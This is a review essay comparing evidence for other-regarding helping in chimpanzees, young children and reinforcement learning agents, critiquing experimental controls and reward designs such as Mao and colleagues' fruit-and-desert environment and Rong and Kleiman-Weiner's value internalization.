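Some researchers think chimpanzees help others because they expect something in return. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* (2023) summarises an experiment in which one chimpanzee appeared to pass up a guaranteed meal and let another decide for both of them. The second was then more likely to choose an option that fed them both. In *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* (2023), Tomasello accepts that apes help fairly readily when they give up little by doing so. He suggests that an ape that helps a non-friend is in effect offering friendship, perhaps in anticipation of later help. If he is right, the preference behind the helping may not be other-regarding, because the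 helper expects to gain, even if Melis and colleagues are correct that the helping is not accidental.

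## Young children helping and sharing

To show that chimpanzees lack a concern for others that humans have, researchers need humans who pass the same kind of test. They have mostly tested young children, who have had less time than adults to learn manners or start worrying about their reputations. The children's results are split much like the apes'. Toddlers readily pick up something a stranger has dropped, but when they can choose food for a partner who waits quietly, they seem to choose at random.

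### Picking up what an adult has dropped

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, put 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations where a man they had just met was having trouble. In one, he dropped a marker and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while his hands were full of magazines. In a third, he tried to grasp a spoon through a small hole in a box, unaware of a flap on the side.

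Each task had a control version with the same objects but no sign that the man needed help. For example, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet while trying to put the magazines on top of it. A child who just likes tidying up or carrying things should behave the same way in both versions. Earlier observers had seen toddlers join in with household chores, but without a control they could not tell whether the children were helping or just enjoying the activity. The man was present in both versions, so his company alone cannot explain a difference between them, unlike in experiments that compared a dog or ape with an empty enclosure.

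Each child saw five tasks in the experimental version and five in the control version. In six of the ten tasks, children helped reliably more often when the man had a problem than in the control version, and 22 of the 24 children helped at least once. In 84% of cases, the help came in the first ten seconds, while the man was looking only at the object. He began glancing at the child after ten seconds and named his problem only after 20. He never rewarded or praised the children for helping.

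The other four tasks showed no reliable difference, but with only 12 children in each group, a modest difference would have been easy to miss. The children may also have had trouble understanding some of the problems. Warneken and Tomasello suggest difficulty understanding as one reason why three young chimpanzees, given similar tasks, helped only when a person was reaching for something.

In the 2007 experiments, Warneken and colleagues tested whether a reward would increase helping. A woman was writing a letter when another adult snatched her pen and left it out of her reach. She then either reached for the pen or only looked at it, and either offered a toy cube in exchange or offered nothing. The children needed the cubes to play an exciting game. Nine 18-month-olds took part in each of the four combinations, with ten trials per child. The children handed over the pen more often when she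 reached for it, but the cube made no reliable difference, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been working for cubes.

### Making help costly

These tasks take little effort for a child. To make helping harder, Warneken and colleagues put obstacles between the pen and the 22 children who had already helped at least once. The children kept fetching the pen, but they now did so about as often when the woman was not reaching for it as when she was. Warneken and colleagues think the children had learned in the first experiment that she wanted the pen, and those who had helped most before did tend to help most again. This is plausible, but a habit of fetching pens would produce the same result. Toddlers also may not much mind climbing over things.

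A better test gives the child an attractive toy as a competing reward. In Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), children had to leave a light-up musical toy and cross the room to pick up an object that an adult had dropped. On 73% of trials they were playing with the toy just before the object fell, yet they helped on almost three-quarters of all trials.

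Young children find it harder to give up a possession than to help in other ways. Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010), in *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior*, tested 65 children aged 18 and 30 months. Children of both ages readily helped an adult who needed something done, but they were much less willing to give her their own blanket or a special toy from home. They helped in otherwise identical situations where they did not have to give up anything of their own.

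In other experiments, young children were more willing to give something up for someone else. Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior*, gave 45 four-year-olds the chance to help an adult get a reward out of an unfamiliar box. Some heard that they would lose the reward if they helped, some that they would get it if they helped, and some heard nothing about the consequences. Nielsen and colleagues expected the prospect of losing the reward to reduce helping, but it did not. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (2020), infants gave an adult desirable food even when they had reason to want it themselves. The adult did not ask for the food in words, and a table blocked her way, so the infants could have taken it to their parent and eaten it.

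These results make it difficult to estimate how quickly helping declines as it requires more sacrifice, because each experiment used only one or two levels of sacrifice, and the sacrifices were of different kinds. Measuring the decline would require many levels of one kind of sacrifice. This is easier with the reinforcement learning agents that researchers later tested in a simulated environment modelled on toddler helping.

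### Rewards that reduce later helping

The musical toys were part of an experiment on what happens when rewards stop. In the first phase, a woman at a desk dropped pens, paper balls and similar objects and responded to help in one of three ways. She gave some children a toy cube and told them it was for helping. She thanked and praised others by name. With the rest, she just took the object and went on working.

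The second phase began once a child had helped five times. It consisted of nine more trials, with a toy in the far corner and no rewards or praise. Children who had received no response in the first phase helped on 89% of these trials and those who had received praise helped on 81%, but the difference was not reliable. Children who had received cubes helped on only 53%.

If the cubes had only added an incentive, removing them should have returned those children to about 89%. The lower rate suggests that the reward had changed their reason for helping. In what psychologists call the overjustification effect, people who are rewarded for something they already like doing may come to see the reward as their reason for doing it, and lose interest when it stops. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that toddlers' helping is intrinsically motivated, meaning they do it for its own sake.

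A simpler possibility is that children who had come to expect a cube were disappointed, which could reduce their helping for a while whatever their original motive. The result is good evidence against the theory that toddlers help in order to earn things, but an intrinsic motive is not necessarily concern for the adult. Toddlers might help because they enjoy fetching and handing over objects. In the classic demonstration of the effect, preschoolers enjoyed drawing, which did not involve helping anybody. The rates also come from a select group of 12 children in each condition. Another 18 children never reached the second phase because they would not leave their parent or helped too rarely.

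### Three games with sweets

Helping tasks show little about how a child weighs its own payoff against another person's. In *Egalitarianism in young children* (2008), Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach used three choices designed to separate the motives. They asked 229 Swiss children aged three to eight to allocate sweets between themselves and an anonymous partner. One option was always one sweet each, or (1,1), with the child's own sweets listed first. The alternative was (1,0) in the prosocial game, (2,0) in the sharing game and (1,2) in the envy game.

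The weighted model and the Fehr–Schmidt formula make the following predictions.

| Choice (child, partner) | Selfish child | Altruistic child, with weight w on the partner's sweets | Inequity-averse child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial game: (1,1) or (1,0) | No preference | (1,1) if w is above 0 | (1,1) if β is above 0 |
| Sharing game: (1,1) or (2,0) | (2,0) | (1,1) only if w is above 1 | (1,1) only if β is above 0.5 |
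| Envy game: (1,1) or (1,2) | No preference | (1,2) if w is above 0 | (1,1) if α is above 0 |

In the weighted model of the sharing game, (1,1) is worth 1 + w and (2,0) is worth 2, so the child shares only if it values the partner's sweet more than its own second sweet. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, (1,1) is worth 1 and (2,0) is worth 2 − 2β, so the child shares only if β is greater than 1/2. Sharing is therefore strong evidence of an other-regarding preference, but keeping both sweets does not show that a child is selfish, because a moderately altruistic child would keep them too.

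In the envy game, an altruistic child would choose (1,2), while an inequity-averse child would choose (1,1). A spiteful child would also choose (1,1), to stop the partner getting two. The prosocial game separates spite from inequity aversion, because a spiteful child would choose (1,0) and an inequity-averse child would choose (1,1).

Fehr and colleagues drew each option on a card, with one arrow pointing to the child and another to a group photograph that included the partner. They told the children that no parent, teacher or other child would learn what they chose. They asked questions to check that the children understood the payoffs, and excluded the three who could not answer correctly. Each option was equally likely to appear on the left or the right.

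When the partner came from the child's own playschool, kindergarten or school, 8.7% of three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with 22% of five- and six-year-olds and 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds. In the other two games, neither younger group's choices differed reliably from chance. Of the seven- and eight-year-olds, 78% chose (1,1) over (1,0), and 80% chose it over (1,2). Fehr and colleagues conclude that concern for others develops over these years mainly as inequity aversion.

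Many of the three- and four-year-olds appeared generous: 43% gave the partner the larger amount in both the prosocial and the envy games, compared with 16% of children aged seven and eight. But random choices would produce this pattern in 25% of children, and there were only 23 in the youngest group. Children who simply liked the card with more sweets on it would also choose this way, just as chimpanzees tend to choose the tray with more food. Fehr and colleagues had no condition without a partner to rule this out. A liking for more sweets cannot explain the older children's choices, because most of them turned down (1,2).

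The older children's inequity aversion depended on the partner, and only 12% of seven- and eight-year-olds shared when the partner came from a different school. A general dislike of unequal outcomes would apply to any partner, so the children may have at least two motives, or one parameter that changes with the partner's group. Fehr and colleagues also suggest that children may learn at school that their teachers endorse equality as a rule. Children who follow such a rule may choose (1,1) without caring much how many sweets the partner gets.

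How children get the sweets also affects how they share them. Vaish and Tomasello, in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, object that in these games adults give children a windfall and then ask them to give some of it away. Three-year-olds are more likely to divide rewards equally after working together to get them than after working alone or receiving a windfall. The low sharing rate at three and four therefore applies to sweets that an adult has just given them, and may underestimate children's willingness to share in other situations.

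### A partner who says what she wants

The children in Fehr's games had an absent partner, whereas the chimpanzees in the original test had a companion beside them. Brownell, Svetlova and Nichols (2009) followed the chimpanzee procedure more closely in *To share or not to share*. Children aged 18 and 25 months could deliver food only to themselves, or to both themselves and a friendly adult without giving up any of their own. The adult either said aloud what she wanted or kept quiet about it.

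When she was silent, both age groups chose at random. When she said what she wanted, the 25-month-olds delivered food to her, but the 18-month-olds still chose at random.

This result undermines a simple contrast between generous children and indifferent apes. Two-year-olds failed the test under the same conditions as most chimpanzees, with a partner who gave no explicit sign of wanting the food. Children of that age do give food to an adult who speaks, so an actor who chooses at random with a silent partner may care about others but not realise that the partner wants anything. Experimenters who compare children who have a talking partner with chimpanzees who have a silent one cannot tell whether the difference comes from the species or the request. Even a comparison with chimpanzees whose partners beg may not be fair, because a chimpanzee may learn less from an outstretched hand than a child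 learns from a spoken sentence.

Letting the partner ask also makes the child's motive harder to identify. A two-year-old who delivers food after an adult asks for it may care whether the adult gets it or may have learned to do what adults ask. *The early origins of human charity* makes this criticism of an experiment in which two-year-olds gave more crackers to a person who had none than to one who had some. The person without crackers also held out her hand and made a sad face, so the children may have responded to the request rather than her need. A fairer test would keep the request the same and vary whether the food could reach her.

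### Concern, company, compliance and praise

Compliance explains helping less well than it explains sharing. In the 2006 tasks, most children helped before the man had looked at them or spoken. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) describes experiments in which children aged 25 and 28 months fixed a problem for an adult who was facing away and did not know she needed help. These children cannot have been obeying a request, though they may have been doing what adults had encouraged before.

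Praise, too, is a limited explanation for why toddlers help. They help whether or not anyone thanks or encourages them, and Vaish and Tomasello report that they help even when the recipient is absent and can't acknowledge it. Vaish and Tomasello also cite experiments that measured two-year-olds' physiological arousal to test whether the children wanted to do the helping themselves. If the children wanted credit, seeing somebody else help should not satisfy them, but they seemed to want the person to be helped, no matter who did it.

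But praise may matter earlier. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, describe an American experiment in which parents' praise and encouragement on one trial increased infants' helping on the next. The effect appeared near the start of the second year of life but not near its end. Vaish and Tomasello accept that social rewards may foster the earliest helping, but maintain that the motive is largely intrinsic by 18 months to two years of age. Both claims can be true, since praise at 13 months could help build a preference that no longer depends on praise at 20 months.

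Some children may want company more than they want to help. *A construct divided* (2014) raises this possibility for sharing, where children may hand something over from an impulse to engage socially. When an adult stops taking part in a joint game, 18-month-olds and two-year-olds try to bring the adult back, even when they could continue alone. Vaish and Tomasello see this as evidence of a truly collaborative attitude, but the children may simply like company, in which case they would benefit themselves. The helping controls count against that explanation, because returning a marker that the man had thrown away would also start an interaction, and children did so less often. It is even harder to explain help for an absent recipient as a wish for company.

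Some of the evidence for concern comes from children's reactions to harm. By 18 months, children look concerned when someone is harmed, even if the victim shows no distress, and those who look more concerned tend to be more prosocial towards the victim afterwards. Young children also show less concern for a person who makes a great fuss over a minor inconvenience than for one equally upset by a serious harm, so they are evidently responding to what happened as well as to crying. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds helped an unfamiliar child of the same age and adjusted their help to how much the other child needed it. This result is especially useful because an 18-month-old is unlikely to praise its helper or have any authority over it.

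Evidence that children consider need when sharing tends to come later. In *The early origins of human charity*, three-year-olds gave no more to a poor recipient than to a wealthy one, while five-year-olds gave more to the poor one. In *Children consider others' need and reputation in costly sharing decisions* (2025), children gave an average of 7.7 of their 15 stickers to needy recipients and 6.2 to others. This difference suggests that the children were not just following a fixed rule of splitting things equally.

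Sympathy may not always be the motive. Warneken and colleagues mention that seeing another person succeed may motivate a child. This would still be an other-regarding preference if the child were just as satisfied when someone else did the helping.

Early helping may be partly innate and partly learned. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes a view that one-year-olds enjoy helping partly because of their earlier experiences with other people. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* notes that infants help in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, though at different rates. Helping is therefore unlikely to be a purely local habit, but infants in all five countries grow up among people who help them, so experience may still contribute.

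### Giving three species the same task

One team tried to make the comparison fair by giving the same basic task to children aged five and seven, human adults, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The actor chose between two shelves, one above the other, each holding a reward for the actor and a reward for a partner. The actor's reward was the same on both shelves, but the partner's was better on one. The partner was physically present, unlike in Fehr's games.

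The experimenters used two controls. In the non-social control, the partner was absent. In the comprehension test, the actor was again alone but could also take the reward on the partner's side.

The five-year-olds chose the same way with a partner as without one. They had passed the comprehension test, so they probably did not misunderstand the shelves. The seven-year-olds sent the better reward to the partner's place more often when a partner was there than when it was empty, but only when they were getting the better reward themselves. Adults did so even when their own reward was the worse one. The adults' results show that the task can detect a prosocial preference in a species known to have one.

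The chimpanzees' results are harder to interpret. The chimpanzees favoured a partner only when a barrier separated the two animals and the actor itself got the better food. In that condition, they did not reliably choose the better food for themselves in the comprehension test. An animal that chooses better food for its neighbour but not for itself is behaving oddly, which casts some doubt on the positive result. Without the barrier, the chimpanzees made similar choices in all conditions, including when both rewards were theirs, so their apparent indifference to the partner is not very informative either.

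The capuchins favoured a partner only when their own reward came after the choice. Even then the effect was small. They chose the better food on 63% of trials when a partner would get it, 55% when no partner was there, and 85% when they could eat it themselves.

Matching a test across species therefore takes more than an identical apparatus. The rewards have to be about equally tempting to each species, and the actor's own reward must not distract one species more than another. How the experimenters introduce the task can also matter. In an earlier version for children, they presented it as a game, and some children laughed when withholding the reward, perhaps because they thought withholding it was part of the fun.

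Past experience is even harder to match. The same team next paired each child, chimpanzee and monkey with a new partner that always made the generous choice, then tested it again with its original partner. The chimpanzees and the seven-year-olds became more prosocial toward the original partner, even though a different partner had been generous to them. The five-year-olds and the capuchins did not change. A chimpanzee's score can thus depend on how other chimpanzees have recently treated it, and a seven-year-old has already had years of other people's generosity and instruction. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, criticise child–ape comparisons for relying too heavily on Western children, whose upbringing may not represent human childhood in general. Captive apes also differ in how they were raised, so an average difference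 between samples of children and apes may partly reflect their past experience.

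## Reinforcement learning agents helping as the cost rises

In a simulated environment, researchers can raise the cost of helping in small steps while keeping everything else the same, which the experiments with children did not do. In 2023, Mao and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this with reinforcement learning agents that could give up eating time to hand fruit to a partner. Theirs is the founding design for testing how artificial agents respond to the cost of helping. They took the setting from studies of toddlers who put down a toy to help an adult, and the measurement from experiments on how hard animals will work for food.

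The test assumes that, as helping requires a greater sacrifice, someone who helps for moral reasons should be less put off than someone who helps for other reasons.

### Measuring motivation by effort

The simplest way to measure how much an animal wants something is to keep increasing the work it must do to get it. In a progressive ratio schedule, the animal has to press a lever more times for each reward than for the last. The mice in *Accumbal Adenosine A2A Receptors Enhance Cognitive Flexibility by Facilitating Strategy Shifting* got their first drop of sugar solution for one press, the second for two and the third for four. The fifteenth would have taken 95 presses. An animal reaches its break point when it gives up, and researchers usually read a high break point as a sign of strong motivation.

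In another method, a rat or mouse learns that one arm of a T-shaped maze holds a small reward and the other a large one. Experimenters then put a barrier in front of the large reward and measure how often the animal still chooses it. *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* used a large reward four times the size of the small one and barriers 10, 20 and 30 centimetres high. In *Loss of NMDA receptors in dopamine neurons*, normal mice chose the large reward about 85% of the time with no barrier, and less often as the barrier got higher.

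Effort discounting combines the two methods. Each time the animal chooses the large reward, the experimenters make that reward smaller or the barrier harder to cross, until the animal switches to the small reward. The two options are roughly equally attractive at that point, which indicates how much food the animal will give up to avoid the effort.

None of these methods measures the value of the reward alone. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* warns against reading a break point this way, because drugs and brain lesions can change it without changing how attractive the reward is. Researchers try to control for some of these other influences. Chemotherapy can damage nerves, so the rats in the chemotherapy experiment might have avoided the barrier because its surface felt unpleasant. The experimenters therefore put a flat strip with the same texture in the easy arm.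 In *Characterisation of behaviours relevant to apathy syndrome in the aged male rat*, rats chose between working for pellets and eating freely available ordinary food, both when their diet was restricted and when it was not.

Persistence is especially hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues mention a standard way to tell purposeful actions from habits: make the outcome less valuable and see whether the animal stops. An animal that carries on is probably acting out of habit. But in a test of moral motivation, an agent that keeps helping when it no longer benefits from doing so looks committed. A test of cost sensitivity therefore needs some way to tell whether habit or a good motive is behind the same behaviour.

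### Two agents and a desert

The environment is a two-dimensional grid where red and yellow fruit grow on trees and shrubs. It contains two agents, one tall and one short, with different abilities.

| | Tall agent | Short agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can pick from | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only, succeeding on 30% of attempts |
| Can digest | Both kinds of fruit | Yellow fruit only |
| Can tell apart | Trees and shrubs, but not the two kinds of fruit | The two kinds of fruit, but not trees and shrubs |

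The tall agent can feed itself without help. The short agent can get some yellow fruit from shrubs but none from trees, and it does not know which plants are within its reach. To help, the tall agent has to learn which fruit the short agent can eat, using only what the short agent tries to pick.

Mao and colleagues count a helping event when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent finally picks it up and eats it. This definition is strict because the tall agent must give up fruit it could have eaten, and the help must reach the short agent. However, the count also depends on what the short agent has learned. Mao and colleagues trained the short agents alongside the tall ones, and a short agent whose partner often helps has more opportunity to learn to point at fruit it cannot reach. A higher count could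 therefore partly reflect a short agent that is better at asking for help. Pairing every tall agent with the same short agent would remove this difference.

A strip of desert, where nothing grows, determines how much eating time the tall agent loses if it leaves its best route to help. Yellow fruit grows only above the desert and red fruit only below it, and an agent cannot eat while crossing, so a wider desert means a greater loss. When there is no desert, the two kinds of fruit are mixed together.

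The desert's size was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 in training, and 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 in testing. Apart from zero, the test sizes were all new to the agents, and the three largest were larger than any in training. The agents could adjust to the new sizes only through their memory. Mao and colleagues chose this design so that a change in helping would reflect the agent's response to a new cost rather than a routine learned for that particular desert.

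The width of the desert is an imperfect measure of cost. The tall agent can also eat yellow fruit, so it could settle in the yellow patch and help there without crossing the desert repeatedly. Width also affects visibility. Each agent sees only nine cells ahead, one behind and five to either side. If desert sizes count cells, a tall agent in the red patch cannot see across a desert of size 10 or more, so it might help less because it doesn't notice the short agent struggling. This is close to one explanation for why chimpanzees ignore a quiet partner. *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person* describes a video game for pairs of people in which the experimenters manipulated both visibility and the cost of actions. A similar manipulation would be easy to add to the fruit environment.

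### A reward for not getting too far ahead

The tall agent's reward has two parts. It gets a reward for eating fruit, and it pays a penalty when it has recently been doing better than its partner. The penalty comes from the half of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula that applies to a player who is ahead. Mao and colleagues write the tall agent's total reward at time t as

$$r'_{tall,t} = r_{tall,t} - \beta\max(\tilde r_{tall,t} - \tilde r_{short,t},\,0)$$

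Here r is the reward from eating, and r with a tilde is a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$\tilde r_t = 0.975\,\tilde r_{t-1} + r_t$$

The running total is needed because two agents rarely eat at the same moment, a problem that does not arise in a one-shot game. Without it, the tall agent would incur a penalty each time it ate, even if its partner had eaten one step earlier. With a decay factor of 0.975, a fruit's contribution to the total halves about every 27 steps.

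The method comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They describe the penalty for being ahead as a very simple model of guilt. In one of their games, apples grow only if some of the five agents leave the orchard to clean a water source, and agents with the penalty cooperated more than agents without it. Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, because the harm from neglecting the water comes much later than the apples. A learning algorithm has trouble connecting the two, and the penalty gives it an earlier signal. An agent in that game may therefore clean more because the penalty helps it learn something that also benefits itself in the long run. The fruit environment is a better test of concern for a partner, because the short agent has nothing to give back.

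In an invented example, the tall agent earns a steady 0.1 per step from eating and the short agent earns 0.025. The running total of a steady reward levels off at 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40 times the reward per step, so the two totals settle at 4 and 1. The gap is 3, so with β = 0.75 the penalty is 2.25 per step, far more than the 0.1 the tall agent earns by eating.

The tall agent can close the gap by helping its partner or by eating less. The table compares the two, again with invented numbers.

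| What the tall agent does | Tall agent's food per step | Short agent's food per step | Penalty per step | Tall agent's total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats freely and ignores its partner | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2.25 | −2.15 |
| Eats less and ignores its partner | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Helps until both eat equally | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

Helping gives the best total, but eating less achieves about 98% of the same improvement and does nothing for the short agent. An agent that learns by trial and error could easily settle for eating less, since that only requires it to stop picking fruit, while helping requires it to work out what its partner wants. This reward penalizes being ahead but does not by itself specify concern for the partner, so whether the agent helps depends on which solution it finds.

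The smoothing also makes the penalty much harsher than it would be at the same β in Fehr and Schmidt's original two-player formula. There, a player who is ahead and has β = 0.25 loses a quarter of any further gain. Here, a fruit worth 1 stays in the running total for many steps and adds about 40 when summed over those steps. At β = 0.25, a tall agent that remains ahead loses about 10 in penalties for that fruit, if it weighs later penalties the same as immediate ones. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a β of 0.05, a fifth of the lowest value that Mao and colleagues used.

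The penalty also disappears once the short agent catches up. An agent with a positive weight w on its partner's food would still gain from feeding a partner that already had plenty, while this tall agent would not. Experimenters could distinguish the two by giving the short agent extra fruit and seeing whether the tall agent stops helping.

### More help at higher β

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and counted helping events per episode at each desert size. The agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the agent with β = 0.5 as the cost rose. The agent with β = 0.25 did not help once the cost increased at all.

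This order is what we would expect if β sets how strongly an agent avoids being ahead, but the reward formula doesn't straightforwardly predict it. In the invented example, eating freely is the worst of the three options even at β = 0.25, where it gives a total of −0.65, and β doesn't affect the other two because they involve no penalty. An agent that perfectly maximised reward would therefore behave the same way at all three values. Real agents eat in bursts, may give less weight to later penalties, and don't always find the best behaviour in training, so β may have affected helping mainly by changing what they learned.

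The count of helping events doesn't show what the agent with β = 0.25 did when it was not helping. It might have eaten freely and accepted the penalty, or it might have eaten less. Counting the fruit each agent ate would distinguish these possibilities.

An agent can also help more than another without being less sensitive to cost. Suppose that widening the desert cuts one agent's helping from 12 events to 6 and another's from 4 to 2. The first agent helps more at both widths, but both agents' helping falls by half. To compare cost sensitivity, the experimenter has to measure how steeply each agent's helping falls from its own starting point. The comparison depends on whether the fall is counted in events or as a percentage.

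The sample is also very small, since Mao and colleagues report only one tall agent at each value of β. In reinforcement learning, repeating the same training from a different random start can produce different behaviour. Training several agents at each value would have let them check whether the differences came from β or from chance.

### The two criteria and the missing comparison

Mao and colleagues do not treat persistent helping as enough to show a moral motive. They propose that one individual behaves more morally than another only if it meets both of these criteria:

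1. It is less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant, such as helping.
2. It still responds sensibly to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral.

The second criterion is meant to identify agents that persist at everything. The charity volunteer who keeps turning up after the date has gone may care about the charity, or may never drop any activity, however inconvenient it becomes. We would want to know whether the volunteer also keeps driving across town for slightly cheaper bread.

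The experiment tested only the first criterion. Mao and colleagues measured helping but ran no morally neutral task, so they say they cannot conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. The agents may have seemed committed to helping because their behaviour was generally inflexible. Mao and colleagues doubt that the agents would notice if the short agent were gone, and think they would probably keep acting in much the same way.

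Removing the short agent would be a non-social control, like the empty enclosure in the chimpanzee experiments. However, the tall agents had a partner in every training episode, so they had no chance to learn what to do without one. If they kept dropping fruit with no partner present, this might show only that the situation was unfamiliar. A fair control would require some training episodes with no short agent, or with a short agent that cannot reach the fruit the tall agent drops.

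A morally neutral task could instead, for example, place a patch of better fruit on the far side of the desert, with no partner present, and measure how often the tall agent crosses to eat there. The size of the reward would matter a lot. A rat will climb higher for four pieces of cereal than for one, and a tall agent that avoids a penalty of 2.25 per step by helping may persist simply because that is much more than it can earn by eating. The fairest comparison would first adjust the neutral reward until the agent helped and went for the fruit equally often with no desert, and only then add the desert and widen it.

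Even an agent that met both criteria might not care about its partner. A programmer could give the tall agent a large reward for each fruit it drops, and it would then keep delivering fruit across a wide desert while quickly giving up on neutral tasks with small rewards. Continued helping as the cost rises shows how strong a motive is relative to that cost. To identify the motive, the experimenter also has to change what happens to the recipient.

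Mao and colleagues also presented the work at a workshop. In the abstract, they report the effect of cost on helping but no neutral comparison. It is unclear whether anyone has since run that comparison with these agents.

The public version of the environment, called Daycare, adds a selfish reason to help. It is one of more than 50 multi-agent environments described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). The tall agent is now a parent and the short one a child. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, and the parent gets no reward from fruit until it returns. A parent that earns 0.1 per step would lose 10 over a tantrum, so even a completely selfish parent should feed the child whenever that means giving up less than 10 in reward. Mao and colleagues describe no such rule in their experiment.

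Helping in Daycare is therefore weak evidence of concern, even if the parent keeps helping when it must give up a lot. *CoDreamer* (2024) uses Daycare, including the tantrums, to test how well agents coordinate, which is a more natural use. The timing of the help might still be evidence of motive, because both players can see how long it has been since the child last ate. A selfish parent could wait until a tantrum was close, while a parent that valued the child's meals would have reason to help earlier.

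Daycare also lets researchers hold the partner constant, because Agapiou and colleagues supply ready-made children for testing a parent. One keeps trying to pick the fruit it wants until the parent comes, and another gives up after a few attempts and looks elsewhere. If researchers tested parents with different values of β alongside the same ready-made child, a difference in helping could not come from one child being better at asking.

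### What agents with known rewards can show

Researchers write a reinforcement learning agent's reward function, so they can compare a test result with an independent record of the agent's motive. They have no such record for an ape or a child. If an agent built as a positive control failed the test, they would have reason to distrust the test before using it on other subjects.

The three tall agents are graded positive controls, and ranking them by how much they helped gave the right order. This is evidence that the measure can detect differences in this kind of reward. But a test should also give a low score to agents that lack the preference, and Mao and colleagues did not include an agent with β = 0. Such an agent would show how often help happens by accident, for instance when the tall agent drops a fruit for no particular reason and the short agent finds it. More importantly, they did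 not include an agent that helps for the wrong reason.

Researchers could build several such agents and check whether the test distinguishes them. The predictions below assume that each agent was trained in all of these situations and learned to maximise its reward well.

| Reward beyond the agent's own fruit | Does it help across a wide desert? | Does it drop fruit that the partner cannot eat? | Does it help a partner that has eaten more than it has? |
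|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Penalty for being ahead | Yes, if β is high enough, unless it eats less instead | No | No |
| Share of the partner's reward from eating | Yes, if the share is high enough | No | Yes, if the share is high enough |
| Bonus for every fruit it drops | Yes, if the bonus is high enough | Yes | Yes, if the bonus is high enough |

On its own, the desert distinguishes only the selfish agent from the others. An agent that gets a bonus for dropping fruit can look as devoted as one that values its partner's meals, until the experimenter makes the fruit useless to the partner. This is the reversed-consequences check from the earlier controls, and it tests the motive more directly than raising the cost of helping does.

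One could object that the test is circular. Mao and colleagues put a penalty for inequality into the reward function, then found that agents with a larger penalty helped more. Anyone could have learned the agents' motives by reading the code, so the result adds little to our knowledge of these three agents.

The test is still informative, because what an agent learns can differ from its reward function. All three agents were penalised for being ahead, but one did not help once the cost rose, and nobody could have been sure of that from the formula. The test also included desert sizes the agents had never encountered, so it measured whether the behaviour carried over to new situations. It could be more useful for agents whose motives nobody wrote down. If it can reliably rank agents with known rewards, without ranking those that help for a bonus as other-regarding, there is some reason to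 trust it with an agent whose training was too complicated to make its motives clear. So far, Mao and colleagues have shown that the test meets part of that condition.

### Taking the reward for helping away

Another way to study why an agent helps is to stop rewarding it. Warneken and Tomasello did this with toddlers, who helped less once they stopped getting toy cubes for it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tried something similar with reinforcement learning agents in *Value Internalization*. They wanted to explain how children keep the values they learned from a parent's approval when the parent is no longer there.

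The first experiment used a single agent on a five-by-five grid. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. The agent learned to go to the square. After the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes, each step still reduced the agent's reward but reaching the square brought none, and the agent soon stopped reaching it.

A second type of agent had an additional neural network, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the agent's action. After the caregiver left, the agent received the network's prediction in place of the missing reward. If P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when it is absent, the agent's total reward is

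$$U = R_{environment} + P \times R_{caregiver} + (1 - P) \times R_{internal}$$

The agents with this network went on reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then applied the method to helping. In the new grids, a boulder blocked another player's only path to the green square. The agent could pick up and move the boulder, and the caregiver rewarded the agent only when the other player reached the square. The other player was a simple program that walked to the square if it could find a path and otherwise stayed still. All agents learned to clear the way. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the agents without an internal reward model quickly stopped helping, while those with one kept helping in grids they had not seen. These results are averages over ten training runs.

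The experiment shows fairly clearly that the agents that stopped had moved the boulder for the caregiver's reward. The agents that continued are harder to interpret. They cannot have been acting from habit alone, because the other agents had learned the same behaviour and lost it. But the agents that continued were still getting a reward for helping, which now came from inside the agent. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they act altruistically.

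Whether this counts as an other-regarding preference depends on what the internal reward responds to. If it responds to the other player's arrival at the square, the agent's choices depend on what happens to that player, and the agent gets nothing from the environment in return. If it responds to the boulder being out of the way, the agent has learned to find moving boulders rewarding. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver who rewarded the agent for moving the boulder would teach it that moving boulders was the goal, so they gave the reward only when the other player arrived. But the boulder blocked the other player in every grid they generated, so moving it was always useful. Adding grids where the other player already had a clear path, or where there was no other player, would show which of these the internal reward responds to.

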